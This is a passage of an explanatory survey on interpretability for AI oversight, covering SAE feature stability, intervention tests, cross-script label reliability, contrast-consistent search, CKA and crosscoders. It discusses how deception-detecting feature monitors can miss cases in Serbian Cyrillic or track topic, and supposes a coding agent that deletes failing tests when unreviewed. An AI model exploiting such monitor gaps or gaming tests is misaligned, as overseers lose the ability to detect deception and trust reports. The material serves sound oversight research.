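The best evidence that recurrence can reveal failures hidden by plausible labels comes from a control experiment. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatically generated descriptions of the resulting features still scored well, but the proportion of stable features fell sharply.

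However, a feature that fails to recur isn't necessarily an error. The unstable features in different SAEs pointed in different directions, but together they filled much the same region of activation space. For example, one SAE might describe the circle's plane by the directions 0° and 90°, and another by 45° and 135°. Both describe the same plane, but no direction in one closely matches a direction in the other once the threshold is a little above 0.7.

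Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. Of 100 features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in one shared plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, while the 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, although they were just as real. The researchers caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a language model.

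Recurrence also does not show that a feature is basic. All 96 SAEs had the same training objective, which favours using few features at a time. If that objective favours a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features, it will do so with every seed. Agreement among SAEs that share a bias is therefore weak evidence against that bias, just as agreement among judges is weak evidence when their errors are correlated.

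Feature stability also depends on the type of SAE. In the main experiment, each SAE kept only the 64 strongest features for each activation. An older type, which discourages strong activity with a penalty, had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones at a similar number of active features. But it explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89%. An overseer who judged SAEs only by recurrence would choose the older type and get a less complete description of the activations.

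A feature would be more convincing if it recurred across methods with different biases, as would an explanation that recurred across networks. The evidence from modular-addition networks is mixed on whether explanations recur. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings led to different circuits, and that some architectures used far more frequencies than others. Nguyen credits the same paper with bringing all the known methods under a single, more abstract description. The general strategy may therefore recur across networks, while the particular frequencies and neurons are partly accidental.

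### What interventions can and can't settle

Interventions give stronger evidence because they test whether the model uses what a view shows. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The Jacobian lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" component of the activations with an equally large "Rugby" component, the model answered "Rugby".

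They also checked whether the lens directions mattered more than the rest of the activation. For many concepts, they found the direction in which activations moved when the prompt was about that concept. They split each direction into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the direction's variance. They then scaled both parts to the same strength and swapped concepts using one or the other. Swapping the lens part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. This is good evidence that a small part of the activation largely determines what the model reports. Principal component analysis could easily overlook such a part because it ranks directions by variance.

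But this kind of test gives stronger evidence for a subspace of activation space than for a particular basis. Deleting the circle's plane removes the model's information about the number, and the effect is the same whether the researcher describes the plane by cos and sin or by two other axes. The experiment would confirm that the plane matters but give no reason to prefer either pair of axes.

A finer test might change one intermediate value at a time. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such tests rule out all but one explanation. They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation of the kinds they considered. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is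 true and that they aren't both true, or checking separately for "first without second" and "second without first". These methods use different intermediate values, so they are incompatible accounts of what happens inside the network.

Méloux and colleagues changed an intermediate value in a candidate algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network's activations, and checked whether the outputs still matched. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly in the same network, and each fitted several different groups of neurons. The researchers also tried first finding parts of the network that could compute XOR by themselves, then interpreting them. They found many such parts, and more than one valid interpretation for a given part.

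A perfect score on an intervention test therefore doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. It is less clear how much this matters for large models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language model has many more inputs that could expose a wrong explanation, but also vastly more neurons in which one could happen to fit. Researchers also can't test every candidate explanation on every input, so they might never notice that a second one passes.

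The reply is partly right, because recurrence can filter out features that come from the SAE's training, and interventions can filter out those the model doesn't use. But several incompatible explanations may survive both tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept this and require only that an explanation predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. That seems reasonable for oversight, provided the surviving explanations make the same predictions in the situations the overseer cares about.

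Records of a model's behaviour might not distinguish between two explanations of it. Suppose one explanation is that a coding agent deletes failing tests when it is short of time, and another is that it does so when nobody will review its changes. If every recorded deletion happened under time pressure and without review, both explanations fit the records equally well. An overseer can distinguish between them by giving the agent plenty of time and no reviewer, then checking whether it still deletes failing tests.

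## Testing internal features with rewritten inputs

An overseer can test whether the English label on an SAE feature is accurate by rewriting an input without changing its meaning, running the model again and checking whether the feature is still active. A feature that tracks Olympic athletes should be active on text about an Olympic skier, whether the text is in English, in Russian or paraphrased, and inactive on text about tax law. The test is similar to comparing a model's answers across languages, but it can reveal a difference inside the model even when the answers agree.

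Some labels are likely to fail on rewritten inputs. For example, a model that saw mostly English examples of a feature may write a label that describes only how the feature behaves in English.

### One sentence in two alphabets

A feature that is active on an English sentence but not on its translation is hard to interpret, because the translation may have changed the meaning. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) reduces this problem by using Serbian, which is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other, so "Beograd" becomes "Београд" and only the script changes.

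Karne took 300 sentences from news, instructional texts and travel guides, each in English, Russian, Serbian in Latin script and Serbian in Cyrillic. Each version was tested alongside a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length in the same language and script, for a total of 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked them, correcting 4% of the English, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian, usually by changing one to three words.

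The model was Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. At each layer, Karne used an SAE with 16,384 features to turn the activation at a text's last token into a list of active features. At layer 31, the average text had about 22 active features.

To compare two lists, Karne used the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one:

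J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one text activates features for travel, rivers, the past tense and English, and another activates features for travel, rivers, the past tense and Russian. They share three of the five distinct features, so the index is 0.6. The index is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common.

The table gives Karne's averages over all layers. The last column converts them into a number of shared features, assuming each text has exactly 22.

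| What differs | Texts compared | Mean Jaccard index | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin script | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 15 |
| Everything except meaning | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| Meaning as well | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

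An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share more than half of their active features, despite having different words, grammar and letters. The overlap index peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. This overlap is good evidence that many features respond to something close to meaning. But about 3 of the 22 features change when Serbian text is switched from one alphabet to the other, even though its meaning stays the same.

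The model splits the average Serbian sentence into 45 tokens in Cyrillic and about 40 in Latin script, but this gap in length accounted for only about 3% of the variation in overlap between sentences. The ranking of the comparisons was the same with much larger SAEs and in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another company. The values were less stable, and changing the script in Llama gave an average index of 0.48 instead of 0.73. Overlaps can also be low when the language stays the same. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the features selected under different transformations of a prompt had a mean index of about 0.35.

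### Labelled features that miss the same meaning

Karne tested whether individual features' labels are accurate, which overlap between lists doesn't show. The test covered the four layers for which Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, provides labels. A feature was tested on a sentence only if it was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Its label, which Claude Sonnet wrote, also had to describe a topic or meaning rather than, say, a script or a kind of punctuation. The *miss rate* is the share of these feature-sentence pairs in which the feature is inactive on another version of the sentence.

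| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate ÷ Latin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features missed 7.3% of the English paraphrases and an average of 30.1% of the Serbian originals, about four times as many. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Some failures were the reverse, as when a feature labelled "diseases and conditions" missed a sentence about infectious diseases only in Serbian Latin. A second set of labels, from Google's Gemini, gave almost the same ratios between the two scripts.

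The factor of four comes partly from the features becoming more reliable in English, where the miss rate halves between layers 16 and 53. The Serbian miss rate at layer 53 is only about twice the rate for the Russian originals.

Karne also warns that the differences between languages are upper bounds because of how the features were selected. Each feature had already responded to the English original and the Russian paraphrase, which gave it an advantage on the English paraphrase and the Russian original, since these reword the same texts. It had no such advantage on either Serbian version. Features chosen for being active in Serbian and Russian would probably have looked better in Serbian and worse in English, and repeating the test with them would show how much of the gap comes from the selection. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, since neither was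 used to choose features. At layer 53, its 95% interval runs from 1.23 to 1.48.

Karne's procedure excluded any feature that worked in English but not in Russian. Someone who chose features by reading only their labels would have no reason to exclude these, so the selection may also hide failures they would encounter.

The miss rate is best read as a measure of how inconsistently features respond to the same sentence, rather than how often they fail to detect the concept in their label. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and judged that 92% of the labels at least partly described the texts that activated their feature most strongly. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences where the misses occurred. For instance, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiations with prisoners,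 but inactive on the Cyrillic version. This wasn't a failure to detect emergency preparedness, because the sentence wasn't about that, but the label still didn't explain why the feature was active on the other versions. Karne was the only person to do this check and could see which layer and script each miss came from.

The test used only the last token. A feature that was inactive there might have been active earlier in the sentence, so a monitor that checks every token might miss less. A more general feature might also have responded in place of the inactive one. The study covers only three languages, and Karne tested the labels only on Gemma models. An SAE trained from a different random start would contain partly different features, so a result for one feature doesn't automatically transfer to another SAE.

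Karne suggests that features are less reliable on forms of text that were rare in training. English accounts for roughly 40% to 45% of web pages, Russian for 6% to 7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. Serbian users write more in Latin script than in Cyrillic. The miss rates rise as the form of text gets rarer, but four versions of a text are too few to establish the cause.

### Hindi in Latin letters

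Another experiment seems to contradict the high overlap between the two Serbian versions. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, rewrote Hindi, Chinese and other text in Latin letters, then looked for neurons and SAE features that respond mainly to one language. The sets found for the romanized and native-script versions of the same text were largely different, with a Jaccard index typically below 0.3. The romanized text also shared almost none of these neurons and features with English, so the model wasn't simply treating it as English. Even removing the accents from romanized Hindi produced a largely different set.

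The two results are compatible because they cover different sets of features. A Hindi sentence might activate 20 features, 17 for its content and 3 that respond mainly to Hindi in its usual script. If romanizing the sentence replaced those 3 with 3 others, the index would be 17/23, or 0.74, for all features and zero for the language features. Karne measured something like the first number, and Verma and colleagues measured something like the second.

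The texts also differed in how familiar they were. Karne points out that a model has rarely seen text romanized by a conversion program, whereas people write Serbian in both scripts. Verma and colleagues considered whether the separation arose because their models couldn't read the romanized text, but it persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which could translate that text reasonably well. A model can therefore understand two versions of a text and still respond to them with different language features.

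These features affect what the model writes. When the researchers replaced the activations of neurons specific to native-script Hindi with their average values on English text, a small Llama model switched from Hindi to fluent English. Shuffling word order had much less effect on which neurons and features responded to the language, which suggests that the neurons and features depend more on letters and words than on grammar.

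Script may be partly separable from meaning inside the model. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) compared activations for the same Hindi and Arabic sentences in native and Latin script. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes could hardly distinguish the scripts in early layers but did so almost perfectly in later ones. The researchers then added the average difference between the two scripts' activations to the model's activations while it was writing. This usually changed the script of the answer and largely preserved its meaning. For example, the model gave a sensible answer to a Hindi question about managing time, in Hindi written in Latin letters.

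The late separation fits Karne's finding that the gap between the Serbian scripts grows with depth. It also gives an overseer a reason to test a feature at the layer where the monitor will use it, since a good result at layer 16 is weak evidence about layer 53.

### Searching for truth with opposite answers

Karne began with labelled features and tested them on rewritten inputs. A well-known earlier method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), starts with pairs of rewritten inputs and uses them to find a useful direction in the activations without any labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to find out what a model represents as true, even when the model writes something false and no human knows the right answer.

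CCS starts with yes-or-no questions and writes each one twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is x⁺ and "Are cats mammals? No" is x⁻. Exactly one of them is true, so a probe that detects truth should satisfy

p(x⁺) = 1 − p(x⁻)

where p is the probability that the probe gives to a statement being true. The model reads both versions, and the researchers record an activation for each. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. Without this step, a probe could meet the condition perfectly by giving 1 to every "Yes" and 0 to every "No".

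Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimize the average of this loss over all pairs:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The left-hand term penalizes inconsistency, and the right-hand term penalizes low confidence. Without the right-hand term, a probe could avoid any penalty by always outputting 0.5, which is perfectly consistent.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
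|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

To answer a question, the probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and checks whether the result is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine whether a high value means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy. They also describe a way to choose between the two interpretations without labels.

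Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one option. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS didn't extract.

The researchers also tried to mislead the models by placing wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to still represent the right answers while giving wrong ones. However, the researchers report in a footnote that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model instead of persuading it to imitate mistakes. They didn't test models that were lying on purpose.

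### Why consistency doesn't single out truth

CCS relies on the assumption that few other features behave like truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind disputed this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), proving that a probe can achieve the best possible loss while sorting the questions by any yes-or-no property.

For example, a probe could answer "Yes" whenever the question mentions an animal and "No" otherwise. For "Are cats reptiles?", it gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No". For "Is Paris in France?", it gives 0 to "Yes" and 1 to "No". The scores in each pair sum to 1 and both answers are fully confident, so the loss is zero even though both answers are wrong.

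A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. It replaces a probe's probability p with 1 − p on any chosen set of questions. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum still differs from 1 by 0.1, and each is as far from the nearer end of the scale as before. The answer flips, but the loss stays the same if its confidence term is corrected to treat both ends of the scale alike. An accurate probe can therefore be turned into one that gives any pattern of answers with the same loss.

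These theorems show that the loss alone can't identify truth, but CCS could still find it in practice. The animal probe, for example, needs a direction in the activations that combines the subject of the question with the answer given, and the model may have no such direction. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see what CCS finds.

In one experiment, researchers asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) and two simpler methods had worked well without the added words, but with them identified the sentiment no better than chance. Many CCS probes instead sorted the reviews by the added word with 100% accuracy.

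A more realistic version added a sentence saying that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. They might have tracked what Alice believed, or only whether the final answer repeated the word in her opinion. In another experiment, Alice never stated her opinion on the text, but earlier examples showed her giving wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers, although they differed from the others only in their random starting values.

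Burns had suggested that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so people could examine them one by one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt there would be so few, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be consistent. Adding more consistency rules wouldn't necessarily help, because Alice's beliefs could satisfy those too. The experiments with Alice show that at least some of these competing features exist, but whether there are few enough to examine is an empirical question.

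The original results already hinted that the consistency condition contributed little to CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues had also tried using the direction along which the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations varied most. This method ignores the consistency condition, yet it was right 70.1% of the time, only about one percentage point less than CCS.

### Later tests of contrast-consistent search

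In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested what each term of the CCS loss contributes. On five datasets where CCS worked well in Llama-2-7b, its accuracy was between 87% and 100%. Removing the confidence term reduced this to between 60% and 70%, while removing the consistency term left it between 81% and 100%. The confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, and in these datasets the difference between true and false was often one of them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) raised the same concern, that after CCS removes the most prominent difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

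CCS did much worse on some other datasets, with about 54% accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On several datasets, the result depended on the random start. Schouten and Bloem replaced the loss with a requirement that a direction be consistent relative to how much the activations vary along it, which gave similar accuracy without depending on the random start. They traced the unreliable results to pairs that didn't isolate a single difference. A better mathematical method couldn't fix this, because the inputs didn't specify which difference the probe should find.

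More recent methods have similar weaknesses. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested CCS and several alternatives under three conditions an overseer is likely to face. Some datasets had a feature more prominent than truth, such as a character's agreement with a solution. Others had very uneven training examples, including sets of computer commands that were 99% or 100% harmless. A third group mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no factual answer. No method reliably did well on any of the three. Combining several probes, or adding training on easy questions with known answers, helped only partly.

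A consistency-based method can also fail because nothing leads the model to consider the relevant concept. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Its method, which searches for labels that the model judges consistent with each other, did no better than guessing because the model could not have inferred this preference from the poems.

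### Monitors built on English labels

Someone building a monitor from SAE features might search a directory for "deception", pick a feature with that label and raise an alarm whenever it is active. Karne's results suggest that this monitor could work in English but miss more cases in Serbian Cyrillic, and the label would not indicate the difference. The study covered ordinary topics such as sport and government, so the size of the gap for deception is unknown. Until someone measures it, the absence of an alarm should count as weaker evidence of honesty for a Cyrillic text than for an English one.

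The overseer can run the feature on the same deceptive messages in every language and script that the monitor will encounter, but the experiments on CCS show why this isn't enough. The feature could respond consistently across the versions because it tracks something that accompanies deception in the examples, such as money. The overseer also needs texts in which the two appear separately, such as honest messages about money and deceptive messages about other things.

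| Test texts, in every language and script | What a deception feature should do | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A deceptive message about an investment | Be active | The feature depends on the form of the text |
| An honest message about the same investment | Be inactive | It tracks the topic |
| A deceptive message about a medical test | Be active | It is limited to one kind of deception |
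| An honest report of somebody else's lie | Be inactive | It tracks talk about lying |

Native speakers should check the translations, as they did in Karne's study. Karne also suggests that the programs that write labels could use texts in several languages that strongly activate a feature, or flag features that respond differently to equivalent inputs. The study didn't test either idea. Better labels would show users where a feature works, but they wouldn't make it respond to Serbian.

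Lowering the alarm threshold for the weaker languages might recover some of the missed cases but also cause more false alarms. The SAEs in Karne's study set any activation below a learned threshold to zero, so a monitor would have to use the value from before that step. Setting a sensible alarm threshold would also require examples in each language.

Another option is to translate every text into English and run the monitor on the translation. That could work for screening what users write, since only the meaning of the text matters there. It is less suitable for detecting whether the model was being deceptive, because the model's activations on the English copy may differ from those it had while writing the Serbian original.

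## Measuring how far two representations agree

The Jaccard index compares lists of active features, so both lists have to come from the same SAE. An overseer may also want to compare whole activations, such as a model's activations on English sentences and on their Swahili translations, or its activations before and after further training. A single score for the agreement can be high for reasons that have little to do with what the overseer wants to know.

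### How centred kernel alignment works

Two models may have activations of different lengths. Even if the lengths match, the first number in one model's activations has no particular connection to the first number in the other's. Researchers therefore usually compare relationships between inputs. If one model has similar activations for two sentences about chess and very different ones for a recipe, they check whether the same is true of the other model.

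The standard score of this kind is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). The researcher runs the same inputs through both models and puts the activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate. Subtracting each column's average makes every column sum to zero, which is the "centred" part of the name. The score is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX pairs a coordinate of one model with a coordinate of the other, and it is large if the two rise and fall together across the inputs. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Rotating either model's axes, or multiplying all its activations by the same number, leaves the score unchanged.

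Suppose representation A records the length and topic of a sentence, while representation B records its length and tone.

| Sentence | Length | Topic | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, medical, formal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long, sport, casual | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Short, medical, casual | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Short, sport, formal | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Multiplying the length column by itself, row by row, and adding up the results gives 4. Doing the same with any two different columns gives 0. The numerator is therefore 4² = 16, the denominator is √32 × √32 = 32, and CKA is 0.5. That seems reasonable for two representations that share one of their two coordinates.

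### When one direction swamps the rest

Activations in language models often have a large component in common, whatever the text is about, so they crowd into a narrow cone. Researchers call this *anisotropy*. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98, although their second coordinates are opposite. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1.

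CKA removes the mean before comparing representations, so a constant component can't affect the score, but a direction along which the activations vary a lot still can. If the length column in the example contained 10 and −10 instead of 1 and −1, CKA would rise from 0.5 to 0.9999, although topic and tone would be as unrelated as before. An overseer couldn't use this score to determine whether B represents the topic.

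In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) studied how much such effects matter in practice. They used four metrics and 1,012 sentences in ten languages to measure how similarly 21 models from five families represent different languages. They then trained each model on tasks in English and tested it on the same tasks in other languages, since a model that shares representations across languages should transfer more of what it learned.

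| Metric | What it measures | Correlation with transfer | Tasks with a reliable correlation | Holds within model families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Whether the same sentences are similar to each other in both languages | 0.14 | 0 of 5 | No |
| Average neuron correlation | Whether each neuron responds alike to a sentence and its translation | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | No |
| Mixture-model dominance | How many tokens fit another language's cluster better than their own | 0.52 | 2 of 5 | No |
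| Interlingual local overlap | Whether a token's five nearest neighbours come from other languages | 0.90 | 5 of 5 | Yes |

Only the correlation for interlingual local overlap survived all the controls, including one for model size. The other measures could be misleading. Mixture-model dominance was 0.03 for both XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model, and OPT-6.7B, a model trained mostly on English text. Yet XGLM transferred much better, with an average accuracy of 0.55 compared with 0.41. CKA was between 0.58 and 0.73 for all 21 models, so it hardly separated them.

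Holmström and colleagues trace the disagreement to anisotropy. The mixture-model method first keeps the directions that account for 98% of the variance and discards the rest. In every model with a high score, two directions out of a thousand or more were enough to reach 98% at the layer where the score peaked. At the layers with high scores, probes trained to identify a sentence's language did no better than chance on the kept directions, but were right 96% to 99% of the time on the discarded ones. The languages appeared mixed because the method had discarded the information that separates them.

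The paper's explanation for CKA is less convincing. It attributes the inflated CKA to the cone's shared direction, but its formula centres the activations for each language, which removes any constant shift. A few high-variance directions, like the length column in the example, could still be responsible, but the paper doesn't test this separately.

The evidence for the recommended metric is limited too. It comes from only five model families, and leaving out the OPT models lowers the correlation from 0.90 to 0.78. All ten languages have plenty of training data, so the metrics might rank differently for a language with little, such as Fon. Holmström and colleagues also stress that their results are correlational, and that varied training data could improve both sharing and transfer. Their advice to report how anisotropic the activations are alongside the score seems sound for any metric.

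A model can have a high sharing score and still encode which language its input is in. Probes could recover the language almost perfectly, so the model could in principle behave differently in each language.

### Similar activations without similar reasoning

Large language models from different companies often have similar activations, and some researchers take this as a sign that the models are converging on the same picture of reality. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether such models also reason alike. They gave 16 models 800 problems covering mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Most of their averages are taken over the 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models.

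The models' activations were more similar on hard problems than on easy ones, the opposite of what we would expect if similarity came from getting answers right. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least 10 solved. Pairs of models that gave different answers also had more similar activations (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest, after the fact, that there are only a few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike.

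The similarity also depended heavily on the layer. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The models seem to process the question in similar ways and then diverge as they work out what to write. An overseer who compared only the earlier layers would overestimate how similar the models are.

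Models with random weights had an average CKA similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models in the same comparison. A score that looks high, such as 0.8, may therefore be lower than the score for two untrained models. This may be partly because CKA can come close to its maximum when there are few inputs relative to the number of coordinates. The groups of hard and easy problems contained only 201 and 224 problems, while an activation typically has thousands of coordinates. An overseer should compute the score for untrained models on the same inputs before interpreting the score for trained ones.

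Usama and Chang also claim that models share information about whether their answers are right but hardly use it, though the evidence for this is thin. A probe trained on one model predicted another model's correctness with 66% accuracy, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate. Deleting the directions that the probe relied on changed 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a larger one. Because the probe was so weak, the deletion may have missed the information that the models use.

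### Simple features take up more room

Even within one network, how much variance a feature explains can be a poor guide to how much the network relies on it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, illustrate this with a small network that learned to give two yes-or-no answers about each input. One answer depended on an easy feature, which a weighted sum of the inputs can detect, and the other on a hard feature, which requires combining the inputs in a more complicated way. The network learned both perfectly, and its last step was the same kind of calculation for each. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations just before this step, and the hard one about 5%.

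This distorts comparisons between networks. Suppose a network represents the easy feature as 3 or −3 and an unrelated hard one as 1 or −1. Its CKA is 0.99 with a network that represents only the easy feature and 0.11 with one that represents only the hard feature. Someone looking at these scores would conclude that the hard feature barely matters, although the network uses both.

Lampinen and colleagues report the same pattern using another method that compares similarities between inputs. A network trained on both an easy and a hard task looked very much like networks trained only on the easy one. Networks trained on the same hard task could even look less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks.

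There are at least two causes. Networks tend to learn easy features earlier, and features learned earlier take up more of the variance. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A hard feature can also have several representations that can't be rotated or stretched into one another, as with the different ways of computing XOR. Two networks may then solve the same problem with quite different activations.

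Similar biases appeared in transformers and for features that were rare in the training data. An intention to deceive might well be both complicated and rare. A comparison of whole activations could then miss it, even if it determined what the model did. This possibility is a reason for caution, but nobody has measured how much of the variance such a feature would take up in a large model.

### Finding what only one model represents

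A low score has the opposite drawback, which is that it doesn't identify the difference. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a tool that can. A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of two models at once from a single list of features. To compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the chat model that developers made from it by further training (*fine-tuning*), a researcher does the following:

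1. Run both models on the same text and record an activation from each, h_base and h_chat.
2. Turn the two activations together into one list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero.
3. Give every feature j two directions, d_j,base and d_j,chat, and use them to rebuild the activations: h_base ≈ b_base + Σ f_j d_j,base and h_chat ≈ b_chat + Σ f_j d_j,chat.
4. Train the crosscoder to reduce the errors in both, plus a penalty of f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖) for every feature it uses.
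5. Compare the lengths of each feature's two directions.

If a feature's direction has a length of 2 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, the feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations, so fine-tuning may have introduced it. If both lengths are 2, the models share the feature.

Lindsey and colleagues used a crosscoder with a million features to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand exclusive to each model and most of the rest shared. A few thousand shared features pointed in quite different directions in the two models, possibly because the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. The researchers called their results preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features.

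### Features that only looked new

Many such features may not be new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways the penalty in step 4 can make a feature look exclusive to the chat model when the base model also has it.

The first, *complete shrinkage*, affects features that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's, and the feature's strength is 1. Representing the 0.4 exactly would add a penalty of 0.4 to the training loss, while leaving it out adds a squared error of only 0.16. Training therefore shrinks the base direction to zero, and the feature appears to be new in the chat model.

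The other, *latent decoupling*, splits a shared concept in two. Suppose both models represent "the user is joking" in the same direction, but on some texts only one of them represents it. The crosscoder should learn one feature for the texts where both models represent the joke and separate features for the rest. But its penalty is the same if it learns one feature for every joke in the chat model and another for every joke in the base model. Each feature then looks exclusive to one model, even on texts where the two models agree.

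Minder and colleagues detect these cases with *latent scaling*. They take a feature's direction in the chat model and find the multiple β_base of it that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimizes Σ ‖β f_j d_j,chat − h_base‖²

They find β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations and divide β_base by it. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example the ratio is 0.4, which exposes the mistake. To tell the two problems apart, they repeat the calculation on the part of the activation that the crosscoder rebuilt and on the part it missed. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the missed part, while decoupling leaves it in the rebuilt part.

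They also used *BatchTopK*, instead of a penalty on the lengths of the directions, to keep the crosscoder's list of features short. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts, an average of 100 per activation in their experiments. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a weak direction to zero, and splitting a shared concept uses two of those places when one would be enough.

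*Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders* (Minder and Dumas, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the counts for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with 73,728 features in each crosscoder. The remaining features have intermediate length ratios.

| Feature group | Original crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the chat model | 3,176 | 134 |
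| Only in the base model | 1,437 | 5 |
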